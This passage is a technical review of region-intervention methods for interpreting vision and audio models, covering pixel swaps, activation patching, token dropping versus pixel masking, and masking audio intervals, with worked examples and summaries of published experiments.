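Suppose a feature is strongly active on a photograph of a chef in a kitchen and barely active on one of a man in a park. A researcher can put the man's baseball cap on the chef, or the chef's hat on the man.

| Invented activations | Kitchen photograph | Park photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Chef's hat | 8.0 | 3.0 |
| Baseball cap | 2.0 | 1.0 |

The feature's activation differs by 7.0 between the original photographs. Putting the cap on the chef lowers the activation by 6.0, or 0.86 of that gap, so in the kitchen the feature depends heavily on the hat. Putting the hat on the man in the park raises the activation by only 2.0, or 0.29 of the gap. The feature probably combines the hat with something else in the kitchen, such as a white jacket or a stove.

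Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the two directions of swapping test different things. Swapping content out tests whether it is necessary, so it misses redundant causes, such as either of the two identical eyes. Swapping content in tests whether it is sufficient, so it misses causes that only work in combination with others, such as the cup in the drinking example.

Many kinds of image damage can lower a feature's activation, but damage is less likely to raise it to the donor's level. A rise is therefore better evidence than a drop that the patch's content drives the activation, unless the feature responds to something like the edges of the pasted block.

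### Swapping pixels

For an internal feature of a vision transformer, the procedure is as follows:

1. Choose a donor that differs from the recipient in the content under test but has a similar viewpoint, pose and background.
2. Resize and rotate the donor so that its object matches the one it will replace.
3. Mark the region in the recipient as a set of whole patches, and shift the donor until its object sits in the same place on the patch grid.
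4. Match the lighting.
5. Paste the donor's patches into the recipient, or blend them in.
6. Run the model and subtract the new activation from the original one.
7. Repeat with the roles of the two images reversed, and then with other donors.

Without the shift in step 3, an eye that fills one patch in the donor could be split across four in the recipient. The feature might then change only because the eye was divided differently.

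A simple way to match the lighting is to adjust each colour channel of the donor's content v:

$$v' = \mu_r + \frac{\sigma_r}{\sigma_d}\,(v - \mu_d)$$

Here μ and σ are the channel's mean and standard deviation in the recipient (r) and the donor (d). The researcher should compute them from the surroundings of the two regions, because computing them from the regions themselves would give the green traffic light the average colour of the red one and so remove part of the difference being tested.

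Pasting without blending leaves a seam. If the seam follows the patch grid, no single patch contains it, though attention can still compare the patches on either side. In a convolutional network, the filters cross the seam wherever it lies. A soft-edged mask hides the seam but mixes the two images' contents along the border. Poisson blending preserves the donor's local contrasts and adjusts its colours to match the recipient's at the border. This can shift the colour of the whole pasted object, so the method is a poor choice for testing a colour feature.

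Other artifacts come from combining the two images. A sunlit face on a shaded body, or a head turned the wrong way, may suppress a feature that would respond to the same part in a matching context. A swap can also duplicate a part. If a donor's head replaces a bird's wing, the bird has two heads, and the feature's maximum activation over all tokens may still come from the original head, which hides any response to the new one. Swapping in a different photograph of the same content, such as another red traffic light, gives a rough idea of how much these artifacts contribute.

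### Exchanging cells of a feature map

In *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2019), Goyal and colleagues moved the swap inside a convolutional network. They looked for the regions of a photograph that would have to change for the classifier to choose a specific other class, and took the replacements from a photograph that the classifier already assigned to that class.

The method splits the network at a late layer, where the image has become a small grid of vectors, or cells. If F(x) is the grid for the recipient and F(x′) the grid for the donor, the edited grid is

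$$F^* = (1 - a) \circ F(x) + a \circ P F(x')$$

The vector a is 1 for each cell to replace and 0 elsewhere, and P determines which donor cell goes where. For a 7 × 7 grid, there are 49 × 49 = 2,401 ways to replace one cell with a donor cell. The search tries them all, keeps the swap that most raises the probability of the other class, and repeats until the classifier's prediction changes.

Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Making Heads or Tails*, ran this search on bird photographs and found that it rarely swapped matching body parts, in one case replacing a wing with a head. They added a preference for cells that show the same body part, using a separate network to measure the match, and let the search take cells from several donor images.

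| Search method | Swaps between matching parts | Swaps needed to change the class |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.3% | 5.5 |
| Preference for matching parts | 22.0% | 6.8 |
| Several donors | 13.8% | 3.5 |
| Both changes | 35.3% | 3.9 |

With a single donor, preferring matching parts raised the number of swaps needed, so some of the most effective swaps had used mismatched parts. A search for the largest effect can therefore favour the artifacts that a region intervention should avoid. It is safer to choose the region and the matching donor part before measuring the feature.

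These experiments measured class probabilities; to adapt the method to features, a researcher would instead measure a feature in a layer after the split. Each of the 49 cells corresponds to a 32-pixel square of a 224-pixel image but takes input from a much larger area, as in the networks Zhou and colleagues measured. Replacing the cell over a wing can therefore bring in information about the rest of the donor bird.

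### Activation patching

The equivalent operation on the tokens of a transformer is activation patching, in which the researcher copies chosen activations from a run on one input into a run on another. (The "patching" here refers to the copying, not to image patches.) Let h_i^l(x) be the vector of token i after layer l on the recipient x, and let x′ be the donor. To swap region R at layer l, the researcher sets

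$$\tilde h_i^{\,l} = \begin{cases} h_i^{\,l}(x') & \text{if } i \in R \\ h_i^{\,l}(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and runs the remaining layers as usual. This takes three runs: one on the donor to record its activations, one on the recipient for comparison, and one on the recipient with the copied activations. If the last run gives the feature an activation of ã_k, the share of the gap between the two images that the swap closes is

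$$\rho = \frac{\tilde a_k - a_k(x)}{a_k(x') - a_k(x)}$$

A value of 0 means the swap had no effect, and 1 means it brought the feature to the donor's level. The shares of 0.86 and 0.29 in the hat example are this ratio for pixel swaps. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, normalise the difference between two answers' scores in this way, and *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) does the same for vision-language models. The ratio is unstable when the two images give nearly the same activation.

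The researcher has to copy the vectors at a layer before the one where the feature is read, because copying a token at the readout layer and then reading the feature at that token just returns the donor's value. The two runs also need matching token positions, so *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) places both images of each pair on 768 × 768 pixel canvases, which gives sequences of equal length.

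Copying tokens before the first attention layer has the same effect as swapping the pixels of whole patches, because each token still depends only on its own patch. At later layers, the copied tokens also contain information from the rest of the donor image.

### Image pairs that differ in one concept

Much of the work on activation patching in vision-language models compares two whole images instead of swapping a region. In *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024) paired photographs whose labels differ in one element, such as a puppy lying on grass and a goat lying on grass. They also used pairs of faces with different expressions and pairs of objects in different states, such as modern and ancient buildings. The models, BLIP and LLaVA, answered two-option questions such as "puppy or goat?".

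For each pair of images, they ran the model on the second image, copied in activations from the run on the first, and measured how much this restored the first image's answer. Each time, they copied the activations of one module at one text token. The experiment therefore shows which stages of the model carry the difference between the images, but not which image regions matter.

They compared these pairs with the older method, which makes the second input by adding Gaussian noise to the image's embeddings. With the pairs, the small networks that process each token separately mattered most in the middle layers, whereas with noise only the last layer stood out. In BLIP, pairs made by editing the original photograph with Stable Diffusion gave much the same pattern as the pairs of photographs, despite occasional artifacts such as extra fingers.

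Golovanevsky and colleagues regard the middle-layer result as correct, partly because studies of language models had also found middle layers important. This support is indirect, since nobody knows the right answer for BLIP or LLaVA. Their samples were also selective. They used questions that BLIP answered correctly, which made up only 16.1 percent of the puppy-and-goat dataset.

Experiments on a language model provide more direct evidence against using noise. Zhang and Nanda studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". On average, 0.58 of the attention from certain heads goes to the correct name, Mary. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", these heads favoured John in the same way. When they added noise to that word instead, the heads split their attention almost evenly between the names, 0.26 to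 0.21. Copying back the original activations that guide these heads fully restored the answer after the replacement (1.04 on the normalised scale), but restored only about half of it after noise (0.49). Noise therefore seems to disrupt the mechanism as well as remove information, though Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative.

A pair of photographs keeps each input natural, but the puppy and goat images may also differ in the colour of the grass, the light, the framing and the animal's size. If a feature fires on only one of them, any of these differences could be the cause, so the pair tests a concept without locating the cause in the image. Golovanevsky and colleagues acknowledge that the backgrounds vary but argue that image encoders are robust to this. That may hold for the answer "puppy", but not for a feature that responds to grass.

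In *V-SEAM*, Wang, Hu and Jiang (2025) criticise the method for such unintended changes and edit one region instead. They outline the object with a segmentation model, have an inpainter change only that part (from red to green, for example), and discard about 10 percent of the edits after inspection. They then run LLaVA or InstructBLIP on the edited image and copy activations from the original image back into the altered tokens. Because the two images differ only in the edited region, this comparison does test a specific location. However, they kept only cases in which the edit turned a correct answer into a wrong one, so their results can suggest which layers carry the region's information but not how often the region matters.

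### What a copied token brings with it

In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) used images simple enough to separate a region's own content from the information its token has picked up from other regions. They fine-tuned a 12-layer vision transformer to count black squares and rectangles on a plain background. Every object fills whole patches. One image shows objects A and B, and the other shows only A. They measured the difference between the model's scores for "two" and "one".

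Copying object B's tokens into the image without B changed the answer from one to two, and copying the empty patches into the image with B changed it from two to one. Both swaps worked only in early layers. This is what one would expect from a pixel swap, because the two images differ in that region.

Object A looks the same in the one-object and two-object images, so swapping its pixels would change nothing. But in the middle layers, copying A's token from the two-object image into the one-object image changed the answer from one to two, and copying it the other way changed the answer from two to one. By those layers, A's token carried information about the other object. Copying the class token changed the answer only in the final layers.

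Huang and Chang also trained linear classifiers, known as probes, to read the count from a single token. Probes on object tokens did poorly in the middle layers, where swapping those tokens changed the answer. In the final layers, the probes were more than 90 percent accurate, but swapping the object tokens had no effect. A probe's accuracy on a token therefore doesn't reliably show whether the model uses that token at that layer.

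The mismatch in the middle layers is less striking given that the probe had to distinguish ten counts, while the swap had to shift the answer by only one. With more objects, the swaps moved the count in the right direction but often by too little. In one image with three objects, copying the rectangle's token into a version that contained only the rectangle raised the answer from one to two, never to three. The study covered 20 image pairs and a single small model, and it measured class scores rather than SAE latents.

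Its swap of object A is a useful check for features. The researcher takes two images that are identical in the region but different elsewhere and copies the region's tokens from one to the other. If the feature changes, the tokens at that layer carry information from outside the region, so swapping them cannot isolate the region's content.

Information about a region can also end up outside its tokens. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) showed models three coloured squares in a row and asked, for example, which colour was to the left of the green one. They swapped the tokens of the left and right squares with tokens from a second image, so that each position kept its colour and only the information about order changed. In Qwen2-VL-7B, swapping only the squares' own tokens did not reliably change the answer at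 any layer, but also swapping strips of background around the squares did, up to layer 24.

The strips contain more tokens, so swapping them was also a larger edit. But the model switched to the colour on the opposite side, as expected if the swap transferred the order, and general damage would be unlikely to produce that answer so consistently. The experiment tested the model's answers rather than individual features, but a feature that depends on an object's position could likewise seem independent of the object if the researcher swapped only the object's tokens.

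A researcher can find out how far the information has spread by first swapping all the image tokens and then narrowing the set. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) swaps all of them at a chosen layer. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) compares runs on images such as a yellow banana and a blue one. Copying only the last token left 90 to 98 percent of the answers unchanged, but in three larger models, copying only the image tokens had as much effect as copying the entire sequence.

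### Keeping a token while its context changes

After editing a region, a researcher can also restore its original token but keep the changes the edit caused elsewhere. Saha, Konkle and Alvarez (2025), in *Leveraging Vision Transformers to Propose a Context-Dependent Computational Mechanism*, did this with a vision transformer trained to recognise faces. In photographs of nine people, they widened the nose in five steps, keeping every change within one patch, and measured the model's confidence in the person's identity.

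For comparison, they added noise to the nose or scrambled its pixels. They adjusted these edits so that, before the first attention layer, the nose's token changed as much as it did when the nose was widened. They then replayed the activations from each edited image but put back the original nose token at every layer. Any remaining loss of confidence had to come from how the edited nose affected the other tokens.

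| Area under the confidence curve | Edited image | Original nose token restored |
|---|---|---|
| Widened nose | 1.60 | 1.81 |
| Gaussian noise | 3.44 | 3.47 |
| Scrambled pixels | 3.39 | 3.45 |

A smaller area means a greater loss of confidence. Widening the nose had a much larger effect than noise or scrambling, so the size of the initial change does not explain the result. Restoring the nose token recovered little, even though in later layers that token may have carried information about the original face. Most of the effect therefore reached the identity score through other patches. The sample was small, though, and Saha and colleagues chose faces that the model recognised with only moderate confidence, so that their identities could shift.

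The same design would work for an SAE latent read at another token. After a pixel swap, the researcher would restore the region's original token at every layer up to the readout and measure the latent again. Any remaining region effect would have travelled through other tokens.

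## Pixel edits and token edits compared

A researcher who wants to remove a nose from a photograph can edit the nose's pixels or its patch tokens. As with swaps, the two edits are equivalent if the token edit is made before the first attention layer, the region consists of whole patches, and both edits put the same content in its place. The results can differ if the token edit puts nothing in the region's place, or if it is made in a later layer, after the tokens have exchanged information.

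### Blacking out patches and dropping their tokens

In the best-known comparison, from 2022, Jain and colleagues removed more and more 16 × 16 pixel patches from each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs. For ResNet-50 they blacked the patches out, and for ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size, they dropped the corresponding tokens. They removed patches in random order, from most to least salient, or from least to most salient, using the same salience ranking for both models. They measured predicted classes, not internal features.

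With half of the patches blacked out at random, ResNet-50's predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. ViT-S still spread its predictions almost evenly over the classes. Jain and colleagues also scored how close each changed prediction was to the original in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. Once a quarter of the image was black, ResNet-50's new predictions were mostly unrelated to the photograph, while those of ViT-S were still related to it.

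Replacing black with the dataset's mean colour, a random colour for each image or a random colour for each pixel barely changed the ResNet's results. Blurring reduced the problem, but Jain and colleagues could still roughly tell by eye what a fully blurred photograph showed, so it had also removed less information.

This comparison changes both the model and the edit. To separate their effects, an appendix adds a third condition, in which ViT-S receives images with blacked-out patches. ViT-S did much better than ResNet-50 on this kind of edit, and better still when tokens were dropped instead. This held for all three measures: the spread of predicted classes, the share of predictions that stayed the same, and the similarity of those that changed. The architecture and the edit therefore each explain part of the original gap. The paper plots these results as curves without printed values, so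 it is hard to say how large each part is.

Some of the apparent effect of architecture comes from training. After Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on images with half of their patches blacked out, it kept its original predictions much more often when patches were blacked out. A convolutional network can evidently learn to ignore black patches, but it does not learn this from ordinary photographs.

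The choice of edit and model also affected explanations. When Jain and colleagues removed the regions that LIME ranked highest, ResNet-50's predictions changed about as quickly as they did with a random ranking. For ViT-S with dropped tokens, the LIME ranking computed for that model changed predictions clearly faster than the alternative rankings did.

Stable predictions are only a partial test of an edit, because an edit that removed nothing would leave every prediction unchanged. Jain and colleagues also ran a test better suited to region interventions. They removed people from 21,634 photographs, sparing any area that overlapped another object's bounding box, and checked whether the models still predicted the same other objects. ViT-S with dropped tokens was more consistent than ResNet-50 with black pixels. A good edit for a feature should pass a similar check. For example, removing a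 person should have little effect on a bicycle feature, unless that feature uses people as context.

### Later results for transformers

*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* goes further than these results in claiming that dropping tokens causes no such bias. A 2026 experiment by Sridhar and colleagues contradicts that as a general rule. They fine-tuned a vision transformer on medical images and used the KL divergence to compare how often it predicted each class before and after the edits.

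On one set of images, filling the removed patches with black gave a divergence of 0.170. Masking attention to them, as Jain and colleagues did, gave 0.150, and filling them with the dataset's mean colour gave 0.097. The token edit was therefore only slightly better than black pixels, and the mean-colour pixel edit was better than both.

The test removed up to fifteen sixteenths of the image, far beyond the 25 percent at which Covert and colleagues saw class probabilities begin to drift. Some of the shift may also be correct, because a scan that has lost its diseased tissue should look healthier. We can infer little from this result about dropping a few tokens, but it shows that adding no pixels does not make a token edit neutral.

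Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues compared several edits in Qwen3-VL-4B, and their comparison shows which results can hold when the edit changes. Their score is higher when the answer relied more on the text and less on the image. For the black, grey and blurred fills, they encoded a filled or blurred copy of the whole image once and took the missing regions' tokens from that copy. These edits are therefore hybrids in which a pixel fill enters the model as tokens.

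| Edit | Distance from text-only answer | Average score | Average score, wrong answers | Rank correlation with attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention masking | 0.37 | −0.330 | +0.181 | |
| Black | 2.72 | −0.570 | −0.148 | 0.986 |
| Grey | 3.27 | −0.426 | −0.030 | 0.971 |
| Blur | 3.14 | −0.363 | +0.138 | 0.982 |

The edits gave almost identical rankings of the 100 questions but scores of different sizes. For wrong answers, even the sign of the average changed. These answers seem to rely on the text with attention masking, as one would expect, but on the image with black fills. If features behave the same way, a comparison such as "this image gives a larger region effect than that one" will hold across edits better than a figure such as "the region accounts for 60 percent of the activation". However, these rankings were of whole questions, and rankings of regions within an image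 could be less stable.

### Activation patching as a region test

The studies above remove content. Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching*, instead insert a region's internal activations into a run on a blank image. The aim is to score every patch of a photograph by how strongly it supports a given class:

1. Run the classifier on the photograph and on a plain white image, and store the activations of both runs.
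2. Choose a patch and take the 3 × 3 block of patches around it.
3. Start from the white image's activations. From the first layer to two-thirds of the way through the network, replace the block's nine tokens with those from the photograph. In a model with 24 layers, the last replacement is in layer 16.
4. Let the class token attend to this mixture in every layer. After the cut-off, update the nine copied tokens in the usual way too, but keep all other patch tokens as they were for the white image.
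5. Record the score of the class. This is the patch's score.
6. Repeat for every patch.

The method uses a block of neighbouring tokens because one token often carries too little evidence to change the class score. Izadi and colleagues found that the method did worse with a single token than with any of the larger neighbourhoods they tried. They chose the cut-off after measuring attention in four large vision transformers. Up to the middle layers, patches of an object attend increasingly to one another rather than to the rest of the image, and in later layers they attend more to the background. The maps were also best with a cut-off at intermediate depth.

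The method needs fewer model runs than pixel edits, which require a separate run for each edit. Only the class token has to be recomputed up to the cut-off, so Izadi and colleagues give the model one class token per patch, stop these tokens from attending to each other, and get all the scores in a single additional run. The same shortcut should work for a feature read out at the class token.

For comparison, they built maps from two pixel edits with the same 3 × 3 block. Pixel insertion pastes the block onto a blank image and records the class score. Pixel deletion removes only the block from the photograph. They then judged all the maps by the area under the curve in deletion tests, where smaller is better, and insertion tests, where larger is better.

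On ViT-L/16, the large version of the standard vision transformer, the deletion area was 42.7 for activation patching, 55.6 for pixel insertion and 58.9 for pixel deletion, on a scale of 0 to 100. The insertion areas were closer together, at 73.4, 69.5 and 69.8. Subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area gives one figure per map, where higher is better:

| Insertion area minus deletion area | Pixel insertion | Pixel deletion | Activation patching |
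|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | 13.9 | 10.9 | 30.8 |
| CLIP-L/14 | 31.5 | 12.0 | 41.5 |
| DINOv2-L/14 | 29.6 | 20.4 | 37.0 |
| DeiT3-L/16 | 31.2 | 18.8 | 33.3 |

The pixel insertion figures here differ from the paper's because both versions of the paper print differences that do not match the areas beside them. For ViT-L/16, for example, the paper prints 10.63, but 69.51 − 55.63 is 13.88. The printed values make pixel insertion look about as weak as pixel deletion. With the corrected values, it does better than pixel deletion on all four models and comes within about two points of activation patching on DeiT3.

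Pixel insertion is also a fairer comparison for activation patching than pixel deletion is. Insertion and patching both show the model one block in a blank setting, so they differ mainly in whether the block arrives as pixels or as activations. Deletion tests whether the model can do without the block, and redundancy in the input often masks the block's effect. Deletion's poor results on transformers are therefore weak evidence against pixel edits in general.

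Other methods outperformed activation patching in some comparisons. In the pointing game, which counts how often the highest-scoring pixel lies on the labelled object, activation patching scored 41.4 percent on DINOv2, against 52.3 for pixel insertion and 45.3 for pixel deletion. These percentages are all multiples of 1/128, which suggests a sample of 128 images. The gap to pixel insertion would then be 14 images. On the other three models, activation patching led by 12 to 20 points. On DeiT3, a gradient-based method called Libra IxG+ had a better insertion area than activation patching, 69.5 against 64.8.

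On four convolutional networks, activation patching lost most of its advantage over pixel deletion. The difference between the two areas favoured activation patching by only 0.2 to 2.2 points, and pixel deletion had the lower deletion area on ResNet-18 (12.5 against 13.5) and ResNet-50 (14.7 against 15.6). Pixel insertion did much worse than both. Izadi and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks handle an isolated patch on a blank image poorly because such images are so unlike their training data. This is consistent with what Jain and colleagues saw when they blacked out parts of photographs.

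### Why the two kinds of edit disagree

By the middle of a transformer, a patch's token contains information from many patches, and the patch's own information has spread to many tokens. Erasing the patch's pixels removes its information from all of those tokens, whereas removing its token in a middle layer removes everything that token holds, including information from other patches.

A simplified model makes the difference exact. Let c_j be the evidence for a feature in the pixels of patch j, and let G_ij be the share of that evidence that token i has taken up by the layer of the edit. Suppose that the feature adds up what all the tokens hold and that the shares stay fixed during the edit. Then

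$$a = \sum_i \sum_j G_{ij}\,c_j, \qquad \Delta_p^{\text{pixel}} = c_p \sum_i G_{ip}, \qquad \Delta_p^{\text{token}} = \sum_j G_{pj}\,c_j$$

In an invented example, an image has three patches: a dog's face with evidence of 10, its back with 2, and grass with 0. By the layer of the edit, attention has distributed the evidence like this:

| Evidence held by | From face pixels | From back pixels | From grass pixels | Lost if the token goes |
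|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face token | 6.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 6.6 |
| Back token | 5.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 5.8 |
| Grass token | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Lost if the pixels go | 12.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 13.6 in total |

Pixel effects are the column totals, and token effects are the row totals. Erasing the pixels of the dog's back lowers the feature's activation by 1.6, but removing the back's token lowers it by 5.8, nearly as much as removing the face's token, because the back's token also contains evidence from the face. Even the grass has a token effect of 1.2, although its pixels contain no evidence.

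Copying activations into a blank image also works on rows. In this example, copying the back's token would add 5.8 units to the blank run, whereas pasting the back's pixels would add only 1.6. A high score from activation patching therefore means that the representation at that position supports the class, not that the pixels under it do. Huang and Chang's counting model is a real case of this, since copying an unchanged square's token altered the count.

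Izadi and colleagues regard this context as an advantage, because a patch's role in the full photograph may depend on its neighbours. A patch showing an eye can look like a dark blob on its own and become recognisable only after the model combines it with information from the rest of the face. Their argument is sound if the goal is to find where a model holds evidence for a class halfway through its computation. But the region effect measures what happens when the content of one part of the image changes, so evidence drawn from other parts introduces error. The 3 × 3 block adds to this error, since each patch's score also reflects its eight neighbours. With 16-pixel patches, the block is 48 pixels wide.

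Mixing cannot explain every disagreement. In the earlier example of the dog's face and the ball, dropping the ball's token and blacking it out moved the feature in opposite directions before any mixing. That disagreement came from how each edit changed the attention weights, which the simplified model holds fixed.

Activation patching also introduces an artifact. The nine copied tokens were computed alongside the other patches of a photograph, but the class token attends to them alongside tokens from a white image. No actual image would produce that combination, and Izadi and colleagues acknowledge that the mixed input is unlike the training data. The deletion and insertion areas barely changed when they replaced the white image with a black, mean-coloured or noisy one, so the colour of the blank image matters little. But all of these versions share the mismatch between the copied tokens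 and their surroundings.

### Pixel edits as the judge

The deletion and insertion tests on which activation patching scored better are also pixel edits. In Izadi and colleagues' version, deletion replaces pixels with a constant value and insertion gradually sharpens a blurred image. If these edits distort the model's output, they also distort the comparison. The distortion may be worse for maps that rank scattered patches highest, because removing those patches creates more artificial edges than removing a compact object.

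These tests also cannot settle the disagreement about the dog's back. Pixel effects and token effects both rank the three patches in the order face, back, grass. Since the areas depend only on the order, both maps would get identical results, even though the back's value is 1.6 in one and 5.8 in the other.

Deletion tests can remove tokens instead of editing pixels. *Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains* does this by setting the removed tokens' columns in the attention matrices to zero and tracking classification accuracy. When tokens were removed in random order on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, the average area under the accuracy curve was 79 to 89 percent of the original accuracy, depending on the model family. If a method beats its rivals in both pixel and token tests, its lead is less likely to come from a shared artifact. However, both tests still measure only effects on class scores,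 and a token test has its own bias if the removed tokens hold information from elsewhere in the input.

### Features from sparse autoencoders

Jain and colleagues measured class scores, as did Izadi and colleagues. A search found no studies that edit the same region in both pixels and tokens and measure the effect on an SAE feature. Causal experiments on SAE features usually change the feature and measure the effect on the model's output, which doesn't show which part of the image activates the feature. For example, PatchSAE, cited in *Beyond Semantics* (2026), switches features off and measures how classification changes.

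*Beyond Semantics* offers a reason to expect different results for different features. It distinguishes SAE features of CLIP's patch tokens that encode local information from those that capture the wider context of the image. For a local feature, most of the evidence should still be in the region's own tokens, so pixel edits and token edits should roughly agree even partway through the network. For a feature that captures wider context, they could differ as much as they do for the dog's back.

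A researcher could test this by choosing a region of whole patches and measuring the feature at a token outside it. One run would replace the region's pixels with those of a donor image. Further runs would use the original image but copy in the region's tokens from the edited run, at one layer at a time. Copying the tokens at the input must give the same activation as editing the pixels, which provides a check on the code. If the effect shrank when the tokens were copied at later layers, that would mean the region's information had already spread, as with dropping tokens at successive layers.

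As in *V-SEAM*, the two runs differ only because of the edited region, so the copied tokens bring in no unrelated background. They can still include effects that passed from the region to its surroundings and back. For example, a changed mouth can alter an eye's token, which then alters the mouth's token. Copying the tokens from a blank image instead would remove everything they had gathered from the rest of the photograph, so the result would again mix the region's own contribution with that of its neighbours.

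## Silencing or masking an audio interval

In a recording, the region under test is usually a stretch of time, and the simplest way to remove it is to silence it. An audio feature has one activation per frame, so a researcher can plot its activations as a curve above the spectrogram. If the curve rises whenever someone laughs, the feature might respond to the laughter or to something that often comes just before it, such as a punchline. Silencing the laugh and running the model again helps distinguish the two.

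### Features of speech encoders

In AudioSAE, Aparin and colleagues mainly analysed Whisper-small and HuBERT-base, which both have 12 encoder layers. Each SAE has 6,144 latents and was trained on just under 2,800 hours of speech, music and other sounds.

They used several methods to link latents to sounds. One was searching for latents whose activation separates recordings with a certain label from the rest. Latent 6106 in layer 4 of HuBERT picks out whispering with an F1 score of 0.6, where 1 is perfect. For speech sounds, they used time-aligned transcripts and labelled a latent with a phoneme if that phoneme filled more than half of the frames where the latent was active. In the last layer, at least one active latent had the correct label in 92 percent of Whisper's frames and 89 percent of HuBERT's. This is a lenient test because dozens of latents can be active in the same frame.

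They also averaged the spectrograms around a latent's most active frames, and this led them to two latents in layer 11 of HuBERT, one active where speech begins and the other where it ends. Finally, they joined the frames in which a latent was active into two-second clips, ran a captioning model on the clips, and had a language model summarise the captions. Some descriptions were specific, such as "birds chirping", but a latent that is active on the sound "ba" was described as "a man is speaking".

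All of these methods find sounds that occur while a latent is active. The study intervenes on the latents and measures the effects. For example, shifting 100 latents reduced Whisper's false detections of speech by about 70 percent. Aparin and colleagues do not report editing an interval of the input and remeasuring a latent. *Represented but Ignored* (2026), which studies tone of voice in audio-language models, also intervenes on SAE latents and relies on correlations to link them to acoustic cues. The masking experiments below all measured model outputs, such as class scores, so they show how the edits behave but not how individual latents respond.

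An edit could easily produce misleading results for the two speech-boundary latents. Silencing half a second in the middle of a sentence creates a new end of speech and a new beginning. Both latents would probably activate at the edges of the gap, so their maximum activation over the recording could rise even though the edit only removed speech.

### Masking in time and in frequency

To mask an interval in the waveform, the procedure is as follows:

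1. Run the model on the original recording and record the feature's activation.
2. Mark the start and end of the interval. For a word, a forced aligner, a program that matches a transcript to the sound, can supply both times.
3. Replace the samples in the interval with the fill, and fade between the two over a few milliseconds at each end.
4. Run the model on the edited recording, which must have the same length as the original so that later frames stay in place.
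5. Read the feature at the same frames as before and subtract the new activation from the original one.

Whisper's input always lasts 30 seconds, so a shorter recording occupies only some of the 1,500 frames, and averaging over all of them would dilute the effect. *Mapping Whisper Representations to Human ECoG Responses with Interpretable Time-Resolved Neural Encoding* (2026) keeps only the frames that belong to the recording, which is 110 frames for a 2.2-second segment.

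The spectrogram can also be masked. The formula is the same as for images, but the mask selects times and frequencies instead of pixels. Masking whole columns removes a stretch of time, masking whole rows removes a band of frequencies, and masking a rectangle removes a band for a limited time. Frequency masks are useful when two sounds overlap in time. If a bird sings while a man speaks, silencing the interval removes both, but masking only the high frequencies removes most of the song and leaves most of the voice.

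A researcher can also remove frequencies from the whole recording. Kelly and Chockler (2026), in *I Guess That's Why They Call it the Blues*, took the Fourier transform of entire 30-second music clips, which describes each clip as a sum of about 240,000 pure tones. They then searched for small sets of tones that preserve a genre classifier's label. The average share of tones needed ranged from 0.1 to 41 percent, depending on the genre and classifier. Each tone lasts for the whole clip, so this method identifies which frequencies matter but not when they matter.

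According to the paper, removal is a natural neutral value for audio, so edited clips are less likely to fall outside the training distribution than images with covered patches. *If It's Good Enough for You, It's Good Enough for Me* (2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, says that all of the method's edits are out of distribution and probably also leak into neighbouring frequencies. The later statement is more plausible, because music with almost all of its frequencies missing is unlike any ordinary recording.

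### How an edit spreads to neighbouring frames

Because neighbouring spectrogram windows overlap, a gap in the waveform alters columns beyond its own edges. If the gap lasts D milliseconds, each window lasts L and a new window starts every h, then

$$\text{columns altered} \approx \frac{D + L}{h}, \qquad \text{columns entirely inside the gap} \approx \frac{D - L}{h}$$

A 100-millisecond gap changes 12 or 13 columns of Whisper's spectrogram, but only 7 or 8 of them lie entirely within the gap. After the convolutions, the gap affects about eight audio frames, and only one or two of them contain nothing from outside it. Attention then mixes the frames further. A feature that stays active in the middle of a short gap may therefore still be responding to the sound on either side.

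Masking spectrogram columns leaves the other columns unchanged, but those next to the mask still contain some sound from the interval. In Whisper's spectrogram, each column shares sound with the two columns before it and the two after it. Removing all sound from the interval requires masking every column that overlaps it, which also removes up to 25 milliseconds of sound beyond each end.

Cutting the waveform abruptly also adds an audible click. If the cut comes at the peak of a low hum, the signal falls from its highest value to zero between one sample and the next. This jump contains energy at all frequencies, including high ones that the hum never had, and appears in the spectrogram as a thin vertical spike. Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness of Neural Architectures for Audio Event Detection*, masked spectrograms directly to avoid both these spikes and the leakage across windows.

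In the waveform, a short fade prevents most of the click. A common shape is the raised cosine, which lowers the volume smoothly over r milliseconds from the start of the gap at t₀:

$$m(t) = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi\,(t - t_0)}{r}\right), \qquad t_0 \le t \le t_0 + r$$

The same curve, reversed, fades the sound back in. *Perception of interrupted speech and text*, a study of human listeners, uses 2-millisecond fades, or 32 samples at Whisper's sampling rate. A fade this short still leaves a sudden drop in loudness, so it does not solve the problem with the speech-boundary latents.

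### Silence, hum and noise

Real recordings rarely contain exact digital silence, because some background noise remains even when nobody speaks. *Read My Lips* (2026), which tests a system for restoring missing speech, reports that a simple amplitude threshold locates zeroed gaps almost perfectly. The study also tries three synthetic fills in place of digital silence. One is pink noise, which is strongest at low frequencies, set to match the level of the recording's quieter moments. Another is the original speech lowered by 40 decibels, to a hundredth of its amplitude. Lowering the volume is a poor way to remove content because many models take the logarithm of the spectrogram, which turns the change into a constant shift and can leave the pattern of the speech intact.

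The fill can also have meaning for the model. *Mask-Induced Displacement in Audio XAI via Logit Trajectory Decomposition* (García-Peguinho, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) replaced 1,100 entire clips with a fill and recorded which of 527 sound classes scored highest. It tested AST, a transformer, and two versions of PANNs, a convolutional network. AST and one of the PANNs were trained with SpecAugment, which sets random stretches of time and bands of frequency to zero.

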